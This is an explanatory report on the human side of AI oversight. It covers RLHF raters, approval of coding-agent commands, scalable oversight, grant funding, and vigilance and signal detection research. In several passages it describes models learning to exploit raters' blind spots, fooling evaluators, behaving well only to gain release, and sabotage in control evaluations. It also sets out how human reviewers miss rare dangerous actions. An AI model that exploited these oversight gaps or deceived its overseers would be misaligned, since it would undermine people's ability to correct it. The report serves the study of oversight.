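# Human-computer interaction and human factors in AI oversight research, and why AI risk philanthropy funded them so little

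## How people supervise AI, and who has studied it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people monitoring, judging, approving, correcting or stopping an AI system. Developers depend on it when they train their models, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Most plans for controlling far more capable AI also keep a person involved, even where other AI systems do much of the checking. Human factors and human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers had spent decades measuring how well people do this sort of work before chatbots existed. Private donors who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have funded little of that research.

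The word "oversight" is broad, and researchers have only recently tried to define it precisely. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk, with the aim of making harm rarer and less severe. A user who happens to notice a mistake is therefore not an overseer. Their framework also divides overseers into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI's report on one patient works in real time. A developer who sees errors increasing across many patients and retrains the model works at what they call the systemic layer, and a compliance officer enforces the rules on both. The goals of oversight also vary in ambition. An overseer may only need to take over when the system fails, or may need to catch its errors as they occur. The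 most demanding goal is complementarity, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, distinguish between overseeing a system while designing it, while it runs, and when inspecting it afterwards. They also adopt four conditions for an effective overseer, who needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, command of their own faculties (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. A clerk who can override a decision but has only ten seconds per case probably lacks the knowledge.

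### Where a person acts

When an AI model writes code to clear old files from a company's server, people have already influenced that code through the model's training. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, because people choose between answers more consistently than they score them. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this reduces the number of human ratings the developer needs. The developer then adjusts the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Engineers usually call this method RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

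The mathematics is simple enough to show where the human judgment sits. The usual choice, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the second model gives the two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, then

P(rater prefers answer 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted choices match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Whether the code works affects the scores only through those choices. If most raters prefer the shorter script and miss that it also wipes the backups, that script gets the higher score, and training pushes the main model to write more scripts like it.

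A person may also supervise a model when it works as an agent, meaning an AI system that can run commands or otherwise act through software tools. Many agents pause before running a command and show the user a prompt to approve or refuse it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone does not show how well users catch dangerous ones. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that the check let through.

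The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was about to make the automated check its default. Still, the gap is very wide. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans have used the check instead of the prompts. Users now hear about a command mainly when the check has blocked it and the agent has found no safer alternative.

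The next stage is review of finished work. An engineer is supposed to read the script before it joins the rest of the company's code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite this figure in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, alongside their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, where code output rose while human review comments per line fell. Comments are a rough measure of attention, because a careful reader may have nothing to say. But the trend fits the paper's argument that sheer volume will overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

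Last, someone can stop or correct the system while it runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newcomers to Claude Code interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let every action through without approval also rises with experience, from roughly 20% to more than 40%. Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that these users were paying attention. Usage logs cannot count the times users should have interrupted but did not.

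### When the AI knows more than its judge

Supervising AI gets harder as models improve. The term "scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let people judge AI output that is too difficult or too plentiful to judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues trace two standard definitions. Dario Amodei and co-authors wrote in 2016 about making good use of limited human oversight in training, when people's time is scarce. Samuel Bowman and co-authors wrote in 2022 about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, so people may lack the ability to judge the work.

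The proposed remedies mostly use AI to help the human judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable person decides between them. In recursive reward modelling, some models help evaluate others in a hierarchy that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "ultimately grounded in human judgement". With this kind of help, the engineer reviewing the script would read one AI's claim that a line deletes the backups and another AI's reply that the line is harmless, then decide which is right. This is easier than finding the line herself, perhaps much easier, but if she tends to side with the more confident argument, the mistake can still get through.

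Some checks escape this. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a test suite can confirm that code does what the tests specify, although a person had to decide what to prove or test. For the same reason, training that rewards a model for each correct step works best in mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that open-ended work by agents often has no such ready-made answers to check against. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call the general difficulty a dependency trap: people want AI to help where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but they need human judgment to be confident in the AI there. Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. How well people would perform in them therefore has to be studied by experiment, and other fields have long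 asked similar questions.

### Human factors and human-computer interaction

Human factors is the study of how people perform with machines. It took shape during the Second World War, when air forces were losing aircraft because trained pilots kept making the same mistakes. Pilots of the American B-17 bomber sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two switches looked alike and sat side by side, and proposed giving them different shapes so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. After the war the field spread to process control, the running of power stations and chemical plants, where operators spend most of a shift watching automatic equipment. In both settings researchers treated errors as the result of how people interact with a design, which let them measure and reduce those errors.

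A typical human factors experiment puts people at a simulator or a simplified display. The researcher decides in advance when faults will occur, varies one thing, such as the length of the watch or the reliability of the automation, and records how many faults people catch and how quickly. False alarms matter as much as catches. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, which separates a person's ability to tell danger from safety from their willingness to raise the alarm. Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, may have been unable to recognise the others, or may have recognised some and clicked through anyway. Better information would help in the first case, and different incentives or fewer prompts in the second. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher also needs to know how often the same people refuse harmless commands.

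Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and the design of systems for them. It became a separate field in the early 1980s. Researchers in its branch on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) study groups who work through computers, including crowds of strangers who each do small paid tasks online. Companies have used such crowds to rate AI output. Like human factors researchers, HCI researchers measure accuracy and speed, and they also ask what people understood, when they relied on the machine and what they needed from it.

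Recchia's group ran a controlled online experiment with 192 people from Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. The questions were hard for anyone without specialist knowledge, and GPT-4, which participants could consult, answered 75% of them correctly. Participants rated how likely each answer was to be correct, talked with GPT-4, and then rated it again. A random half first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This design shows whether the conversation moves people towards the correct answer or only towards the model's answer.

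Faas and colleagues ran four small design workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The participants then discussed what they had lacked and sketched better interfaces on paper. Among other things, they wanted a clearer account of their own responsibilities and some insight into how the AI reached its marks. Workshops like these turn up problems that nobody thought to measure, but it takes an experiment to show that a new interface helps people catch more errors.

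Little of this has reached the routine testing of AI. At a 2024 workshop, Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind described a review that found evaluations mostly examine the model without the people who use it (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). Recchia and colleagues see the same gap in scalable oversight. Oversight researchers have rarely studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, though HCI researchers have studied it at length.

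### Who pays, and what "underfunded" means

AI risk philanthropy is private giving aimed at catastrophic or existential risk from AI. The largest giver by far is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026) and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion planned for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which uses a wider count, gives it $409 million for 2025, against about $60 million for Longview Philanthropy, the next largest. Such donors often find projects themselves, but they also publish calls for proposals, which show how their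 view of the risk shapes their grants. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) begins with two worries, that AI agents near human level might acquire goals nobody gave them and that today's safety techniques might fail on systems far beyond human level. It then lists 21 research areas, marking its favourites and discouraging applications in a few. Applicants send 300 words, staff invite the promising ones to submit a full plan, and grants run from $50,000 to $5 million. Open Philanthropy said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, so applicants from fields unfamiliar to them could still apply, but with worse odds.

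The donors most concerned about supervising powerful AI funded methods that rely on human judgment, but left the study of human judgment largely to others. Whether they were right to do so depends on what "underfunded" means, and is a separate question from why they did it.

"Funded so little" can mean that research on human overseers received a small share of the money, which a count of grants can settle. It can also mean that the research received less than the methods' reliance on people justifies. That claim needs an argument about how much a method's success depends on the person in it, whether research could improve that person's performance, and who else was already funding such research. For example, spending 2% of a donor's AI safety money on studies with human participants might be plenty if decades of publicly funded aviation research carry over to AI at no extra cost, but 20%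 might be too little if debate fails because of biases in its judges that nobody had measured.

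## What AI risk philanthropy asked for and paid for

Open Philanthropy has run two large open calls for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended. The first closed in January 2022 and the second in April 2025. The wording of a call affects who applies, because researchers use it to judge whether the funder wants work like theirs. Applicants then have to argue for their projects in the funder's terms on the application form, and staff choose among the applications. The wording of the calls and many of the winners are public, but the unsuccessful applications are not.

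### The 2021–22 call

In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, staff members Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote that AI might do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people later this century, and that systems more capable than people might acquire bad goals and take power. One possible remedy is to train such systems on ratings from human evaluators, but they listed four ways this could fail. A system might do things that are too complex or time-consuming for people to evaluate, or it might learn to fool the evaluators. Even with sound ratings, it might go wrong in situations that training never covered, either because it had learned the wrong goal or because it had behaved well only to get itself released.

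Two of those four failures occur at the step where a human judges. Anyone, inside or outside a university, could apply for up to $1 million over two years for work in one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, interpreting what goes on inside neural networks, making models truthful and honest, and "techniques for enhancing human feedback".

Ajeya Cotra explained the last of these for Open Philanthropy in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*. A powerful model trained only to maximise profit might steal, and human raters could discourage that by marking down obvious theft. But a cleverer model might arrange financial contracts that amount to theft in ways no rater understands. If raters marked down everything they did not understand, the model would be much less useful and lose out to models trained on profit alone. Cotra therefore asked how people who know no economics could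 give feedback that rewards accurate explanations of it, and how people could reward accurate translation from a language they cannot read. She also asked what happens when a negotiation game rewards a model for lying and raters cannot consistently catch the lies.

Cotra suggested that researchers could train a helper model to point out flaws in another model's answers, or split a hard evaluation into smaller questions. They could train a model on judgments people made after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then check whether it matched the judgments people made after five hours. They could also build automatic checks to throw out ratings that were probably wrong. Cotra was especially interested in projects that used non-expert raters on expert tasks, such as programming and giving medical or legal advice, and projects that fine-tuned a large language model such as GPT-3.

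All of these approaches depend on how raters respond to them. A helper model improves a verdict only if the rater reads its warnings critically. Smaller questions help if raters answer them more accurately, but Cotra's description mentions questions that raters can answer "with confidence", and raters can be confident and wrong. HCI researchers and psychologists know how to test such claims. But Cotra asked for projects that would "develop and test strategies" for better feedback, so a good application had to lead to a technique, and preferably to a retrained model. A project to find out why reviewers miss errors, with no plan to train anything, would have been a poor fit.

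Applicants also had to explain how their project would help avoid the failures on Beckstead and Bergal's list, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI takes control from people. Open Philanthropy said it would examine these explanations critically. The requirement was reasonable for a funder whose purpose was to reduce this risk, and it did not exclude human factors researchers. But it probably favoured people who already knew the arguments about this risk, few of whom worked in human factors.

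### Who won

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002, awarded in April 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, has a later version of the page under the same title, which gives a total of $16,604,737 and records a May 2025 change to the amount. Both figures cover the same awards, so the larger one is the current total.

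The later version also names 24 recipients, but it adds four professors, including Daniel Kang under human feedback, and drops four people from the earlier list, including Gabriel Recchia. The four who were dropped had all been listed without an institution, so Open Philanthropy may have moved grants to individuals into separate entries. Recchia's company does have its own entry in the grants database.

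Both versions list universities without departments. These are the recipients under "techniques for enhancing human feedback", with the departments where they worked:

| Recipient | Institution | Department or field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoav Artzi | Cornell University | Computer science (language processing) |
| Samuel Bowman | New York University | Linguistics, data science and computer science |
| Greg Durrett | University of Texas at Austin | Computer science (language processing) |
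| Faramarz Fekri | Georgia Institute of Technology | Electrical and computer engineering |
| Mohit Iyyer | University of Massachusetts, Amherst | Computer science (language processing) |
| Daniel Kang (later list only) | University of Illinois | Computer science |
| Gabriel Recchia (earlier list only) | None given | Cognitive science |
| Victor Veitch | University of Chicago | Statistics and data science |

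None of the eight worked in an HCI or human factors department. Recchia, who had studied how people understand information about risk, came closest. But at least two of the eight later studied people in the role of supervisor. Bowman's group ran debates in front of human judges, and Recchia led the online experiment in which people consulted GPT-4.

Neither list splits the money by research direction. Seven of the 24 names on each list fall under human feedback, so if the grants were roughly equal, that direction received $4 million to $5 million. Most of it went to machine learning specialists, who usually treat human raters as a source of training data.

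### The 2025 call

Three years later, Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million in five months. Of its 21 research areas, it marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three. "Reward hacking of human oversight" was one of the ten it left unmarked. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the scorer did not intend, and here the scorer is a person.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide to the 21 areas, supports this one by citing evidence that human raters miss many errors in AI-written text, including critical ones, and early signs that training can teach models to exploit such blind spots. Projects had to involve people whose assessments were wrong in important ways. Fooling the model that predicts human ratings was not enough. The guide invited research on human judgment more directly than anything in the 2021–22 call.

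Beyond the minimum, Open Philanthropy would have liked to see realistic settings, and weaknesses bad enough that a model could produce terrible work and still get high ratings. It also preferred projects that test whether models learn to exploit human error over those that "simply observe the imperfections in human labels".

The script described earlier clears old files but also wipes the backups. One team might show raters a few hundred scripts like it, vary how long the raters work and how the code is displayed, and record how often they miss the dangerous line. Another team might train a model on those raters' choices and see whether it starts to write more scripts that wipe backups. Open Philanthropy preferred the second project to the first, which is ordinary human factors research.

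There is a good argument for that preference. The human mistakes that matter most for alignment are those that training can find and amplify, and a catalogue of raters' mistakes does not identify them. However, an experiment that only shows a model exploiting its raters does not show whether they were tired, badly informed or struggling with a poor display, so it is little help in fixing the problem. The two kinds of study work best together. Preferring experiments on exploitation also favours applicants who can run reinforcement learning on large models, which few human factors laboratories can do.

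It was only a preference, and the guide left human factors researchers two better openings. One example project under reward hacking was to develop new ways of fixing mistakes in human oversight that keep working when a model optimises against them. A better review screen or a training course for raters could qualify if tested against such a model. The other opening was in control evaluations, one of the eight favourites, in which one team plays an AI trying to sabotage its developers and another designs the checks meant to catch it. One suggested project was to "evaluate the efficacy of human auditing as a control measure". That is close to a classic human factors experiment, but it took up only one line in a guide of many thousands of words.

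Open Philanthropy's terms were mixed for this kind of work. It was willing to pay companies that generate human data, often the main expense in a study with participants. But it capped overheads at 10% of direct costs, far less than universities commonly charge. It offered to route some grants as gifts to get round the cap, which applied to academic applicants in all fields.

Since the 2025 call, Coefficient Giving has run another, on "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning". One applicant was The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research. Its *Grant Proposal* proposes comparing AI critiques of economics and policy papers with more than 100 of these human evaluations. The study would use the human evaluations as the standard for judging the AI, but would not test how well people supervise it. Governments have also begun to fund alignment research on a similar scale. The AI Security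 Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a British-led programme worth £27 million.

### Other grants that touched on human supervisors

Outside the two calls, a few grants funded projects in which people judge AI, or methods that depend on such judgment. Several involve sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts then check the result. The table does not include Open Philanthropy's support for Ought, a non-profit that tested whether many people could answer a hard question by splitting it up.

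| Funder | Recipient | Sum and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Modulo Research (Gabriel Recchia) | $408,255 over two years | Sandwiching experiments, datasets and tests of AI capability |
| Open Philanthropy | Surge AI | $126,250 over two years, amount updated March 2024 | Data for Recchia's sandwiching project |
| Open Philanthropy | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $70,000 | Questions that non-experts cannot answer |
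| Open Philanthropy | Princeton, Wisconsin–Madison and Michigan | $100,000 each | Theory and experiments on scalable oversight |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Kevin Wang | $2,000, April 2022 | Effect of human dogmatism on training |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Paul Bricman | $50,182, November 2022 | Debate with language models |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Felix Hofstätter | $25,383, November 2022 | Manipulation of people by AI |
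| Long-Term Future Fund | Robert Kirk | $10,000, January 2023 | Human evaluation of alignment methods |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Ossian Labs | $55,260, August 2023 | Debate as a check on better-informed agents |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Joshua Clymer | $1,500, 2023–24 | Computing for a sandwiching study |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Yoav Tzfati | $62,150, March 2024 | Stress tests of debate on simple mathematics |
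| Long-Term Future Fund | Roman Soletskyi | $35,468, April 2024 | Scalable oversight benchmark |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Akbir Khan | $55,000 | Computing for debate experiments |

The amounts in the table total about $1.2 million over several years, while Open Philanthropy committed $168 million in 2024 alone. Much of the $1.2 million did not pay for research on people. Open Philanthropy's grant to Modulo Research is the clearest example of funding to study human supervisors, and that grant and the Surge AI contracts together make up less than half of the total.

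The three university grants for "scalable oversight" were only loosely related to human oversight. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Scalable Oversight Research* and the matching entries for Wisconsin–Madison and Michigan describe "empirical and theoretical research" by Jason Lee, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Samet Oymak, who all work on machine learning theory. None of the entries mentions human participants. The Berkeley dataset had a more direct link to people. Open Philanthropy wanted questions that non-experts get wrong even with the internet, to test whether an AI can lead them to the right answers without misleading them. The description closely fits GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that a New York University team published in 2023. AI developers have mostly used GPQA to score models working alone.

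Surge AI recruits people to write and label data. Longterm Wiki's *Surge AI — Data Production for AI Safety Research* reproduces Open Philanthropy's entry for the contracts, including a remark that Open Philanthropy does not usually publish pages for contractor agreements. Studies with human participants often get their participants and data through such agreements, so the public database may undercount these studies more than other research.

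The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that supports many individual researchers, publishes its grants in more detail. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, for which the fund recommended $13.0 million in total. The grants closest to research on human supervisors went to Wang, Bricman, Hofstätter and Kirk, and together they come to about $88,000, or less than 1% of the total. Even this is a generous count. Kirk's grant, for example, paid people to compare alignment methods in order to study the methods, not the people.

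The fund was willing to support research on people. In the same period it paid $4,000 for a study of how creatine affects cognition and $4,500 for an assistant on a survey of 2,250 American bioethicists. The ARM Fund, which the same grantmaking team launched in December 2023 to focus on AI, lists an earlier grant of $231,608 for surveys of experts and the public about AI governance.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained the following year's grant to Clymer in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*. They thought the project was cheap and practical, and that it addressed an obvious difficulty, which was whether a model trained by someone who cannot check its work learns to follow instructions or just learns that person's quirks. The grant paid to rent computer chips. Clymer's team found that the models used to score answers often scored text resembling what people write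 on the internet above text that followed the instructions. This is a useful result about models, but the team did not study the non-expert's own performance. Khan's grant was also for computing, but Khan's later debate paper included human judges, so research on people can be missing from a grant's stated purpose.

Some grants are missing from these lists. In the earlier period, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund to leave them out of its public report. In the later period, 13 did so, and another 25 appeared without their names. One or two well-funded studies of human raters among these grants would noticeably change the fund's share.

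The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, discloses much less. Its evaluators estimate how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant, and software combines the estimates into recommended sums. The fund recommended $19.01 million in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $34.33 million in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Both describe almost every grant as "general support", which the recipient can spend as it likes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was due to receive $548,000 from the 2025 round. The same year, METR published a randomised trial of how AI tools affect experienced programmers, but a reader could not learn from the list that it does such work.

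In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. All of it came from the three evaluators on a special fairness track, and none from the six on the main track. The $163,000 recommended in 2024 for the Machine Learning for Socio-technical Systems Lab, paid through the University of Rhode Island's foundation, also came entirely from the fairness track. The fund kept the separate fairness track for 2026 and planned $10–20 million for the main track.

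### The applications nobody can see

Funders publish the grants they make but little about the applications they reject. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, but it did not break down the rejected ones by subject. The small number of grants for research on human supervisors may therefore mean that HCI and human factors researchers applied and were rejected, which would point to how evaluators judged their work. It may also mean that few of them applied, in which case the wording of the calls, and where the funders advertised them, probably mattered more.

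The wording makes the second history more likely, since both calls asked for skills and arguments that are common in machine learning and rare in human factors, but this is indirect evidence. Open Philanthropy, which described its 2025 call as "partly an experiment to inform us about the demand for funding", could settle the question for that year by counting how many of the 300-word applications proposed to study human overseers and how many of those passed the first stage. The counts would show at what point such proposals were filtered out.

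## Watching for rare failures

Researchers who proposed to study human overseers could have started from an old literature on watching for rare problems in a long stream of things that are nearly all fine. Radar operators do this job, and so do developers who approve an AI agent's commands one after another. People are bad at it, and psychologists have found several separate reasons. A remedy for one may do nothing for another.

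### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for radar operators on aircraft. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth devised. A pointer moved around a blank white dial, one step a second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants had to report each double jump. There were twelve every 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements.

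After the first half hour, participants missed many more jumps, and they did no better for the rest of a session of up to two hours. Researchers call this the vigilance decrement. People who took a half-hour break after their first 30 minutes recovered fully. Mackworth also asked some participants to listen for a telephone message while they watched. They did worse overall, but when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Lost effort must therefore explain part of the decline. But telling other participants in advance that an aircraft would enter a "danger zone", where they should expect more signals and be on high alert, made no difference.

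The decline may be smaller than people often assume. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 experiments with simple visual signals. For still signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small, and nearly all of it occurred within about 35 minutes. Moving signals like Mackworth's pointer produced larger losses, which Teichner blamed partly on tired eyes. He also complained that experimenters gave people little practice and rarely measured how well they detected the signal when fresh. Complex displays tended to produce less decline than simple ones, which is mildly encouraging for code review.

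Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer problems the longer they watch. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes three theories. One is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, and another is that monotony lets the mind wander. A newer theory holds that people who search through images save effort as they go, by speeding up and changing how readily they report a problem. People need breaks if their attention runs out, but the pace of the work and the reward for catching a problem matter more if they are saving effort.

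### When there is little to find

Rarity causes misses even when nobody is tired. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked untrained people to search artificial images of baggage for forbidden items. Searchers missed 7% of these items when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. It occurs even though people can look for as long as they like in this kind of search, whereas in a vigilance test a signal can pass while the watcher's attention drifts.

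Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in their workload from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that they were in a study and that cancer would be common, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The researchers acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was, but radiologists presumably try at least as hard with real patients as in an experiment.

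People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. Hasty answers also contribute. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people could correct many of their misses if the experiment let them change an answer, but a developer who approves an AI agent's command to delete something may not be able to undo it. Slowing people down doesn't reliably help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, and neither forcing slower responses nor having two people search together raised the detection of rare targets.

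Some kinds of failure may also be much rarer than others. Mitroff and Biggs studied players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who often sees an agent delete the wrong file may therefore get good at spotting that mistake but still miss it the first time an agent copies a password to a public website.

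### When the machine nearly always works

Automating most of the monitoring introduces a different problem. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

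After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures, which the researchers called complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So people became complacent here only when they had other work to do, and then they stopped checking a machine that behaved the same way all the time. A developer who approves commands while thinking about a design problem is in much the same position. Complacency means failing to look, whereas automation bias also covers following a machine's wrong advice.

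### Telling ability from reluctance

Signal detection theory puts numbers on the difference between a reviewer who cannot recognise danger and one who is reluctant to raise the alarm. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be placed on a scale. Dangerous items give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags everything above some cut-off. The hit rate is the share of dangerous items that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items flagged by mistake. A function called z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Then

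d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)].

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well this reviewer can tell the two groups apart, and a value of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. The second, the criterion c, is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous, and a reviewer flags 85% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer distinguishes the two fairly well, with a d′ of 1.04 + 1.64 = 2.68. But 5% of 995 harmless actions is about 50, so only about 8% of the flagged actions are dangerous, and the reviewer raises about twelve false alarms for each dangerous action caught. Most people would respond by flagging less. If this reviewer's false alarm rate falls to 0.5% while d′ stays the same, then z(hit rate) must be 2.68 − 2.58 = 0.10, which gives a hit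 rate of about 54%.

| | Ready to flag | Reluctant to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 5 | 4.25 | 2.7 |
| Harmless actions flagged, out of 995 | 50 | 5 |
| Share of flagged actions that are dangerous | 8% | 35% |
| d′ | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| c | 0.30 | 1.24 |

The reluctant reviewer is just as able to recognise danger, interrupts far less and is right much more often when she does. But over 4,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, she misses about nine of the dangerous ones instead of three. Colleagues would probably find her easier to work with, and only a record of the misses would show the drawback.

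Experiments suggest that reviewers do move this way. When targets are rare, hits and false alarms usually fall together. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, attributes this to people adopting a more conservative criterion and giving up the search sooner. Researchers who applied signal detection theory to long watches found the same pattern, with d′ roughly constant. Teichner thought the theory unsuitable for such experiments because people raise so few false alarms that estimates of d′ can be badly wrong.

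The formulas are also an approximation for baggage screening, because they assume that dangerous items vary in appearance no more than harmless ones do. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite evidence for a different measure. Under it, when a reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag items, the z-score of the hit rate falls only about 0.6 times as much as that of the false alarm rate. On that assumption, the reviewer in the example would still catch about 68% of dangerous actions after the change, not 54%. The radiologists' results do not fit a pure change of criterion either. Their figures, including false positive rates of 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, imply that when cancers were rare, c rose from about −0.3 to 0.2 and d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, though with only 50 cancers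 the fall in d′ may be noise.

### Approving an agent's commands

The permission prompts in Claude Code combine all these conditions. Dangerous commands are rare, the agent is usually right, and the user is busy with something else. In the August 2026 study, paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands overall. Anthropic reports that they blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed at 89%.

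This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. A stronger test would plant several commands at random points in each session and track how each person's rate changes. Still, the rate started at only 17%, and most testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session approved it, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation.

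The testers also added little to the automated check. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%.

Anthropic does not report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so we cannot calculate d′. If they refused 3%, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse permission prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused only one in a thousand, d′ would be about 2.0, and the main problem would be reluctance to refuse or not reading the commands at all. Anthropic may well already have the count of refused harmless commands needed to tell which it was.

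Everyday use suggests that many Claude Code users have stopped reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts and described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later figure is 97%, although better models might also have given users fewer reasons to refuse. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

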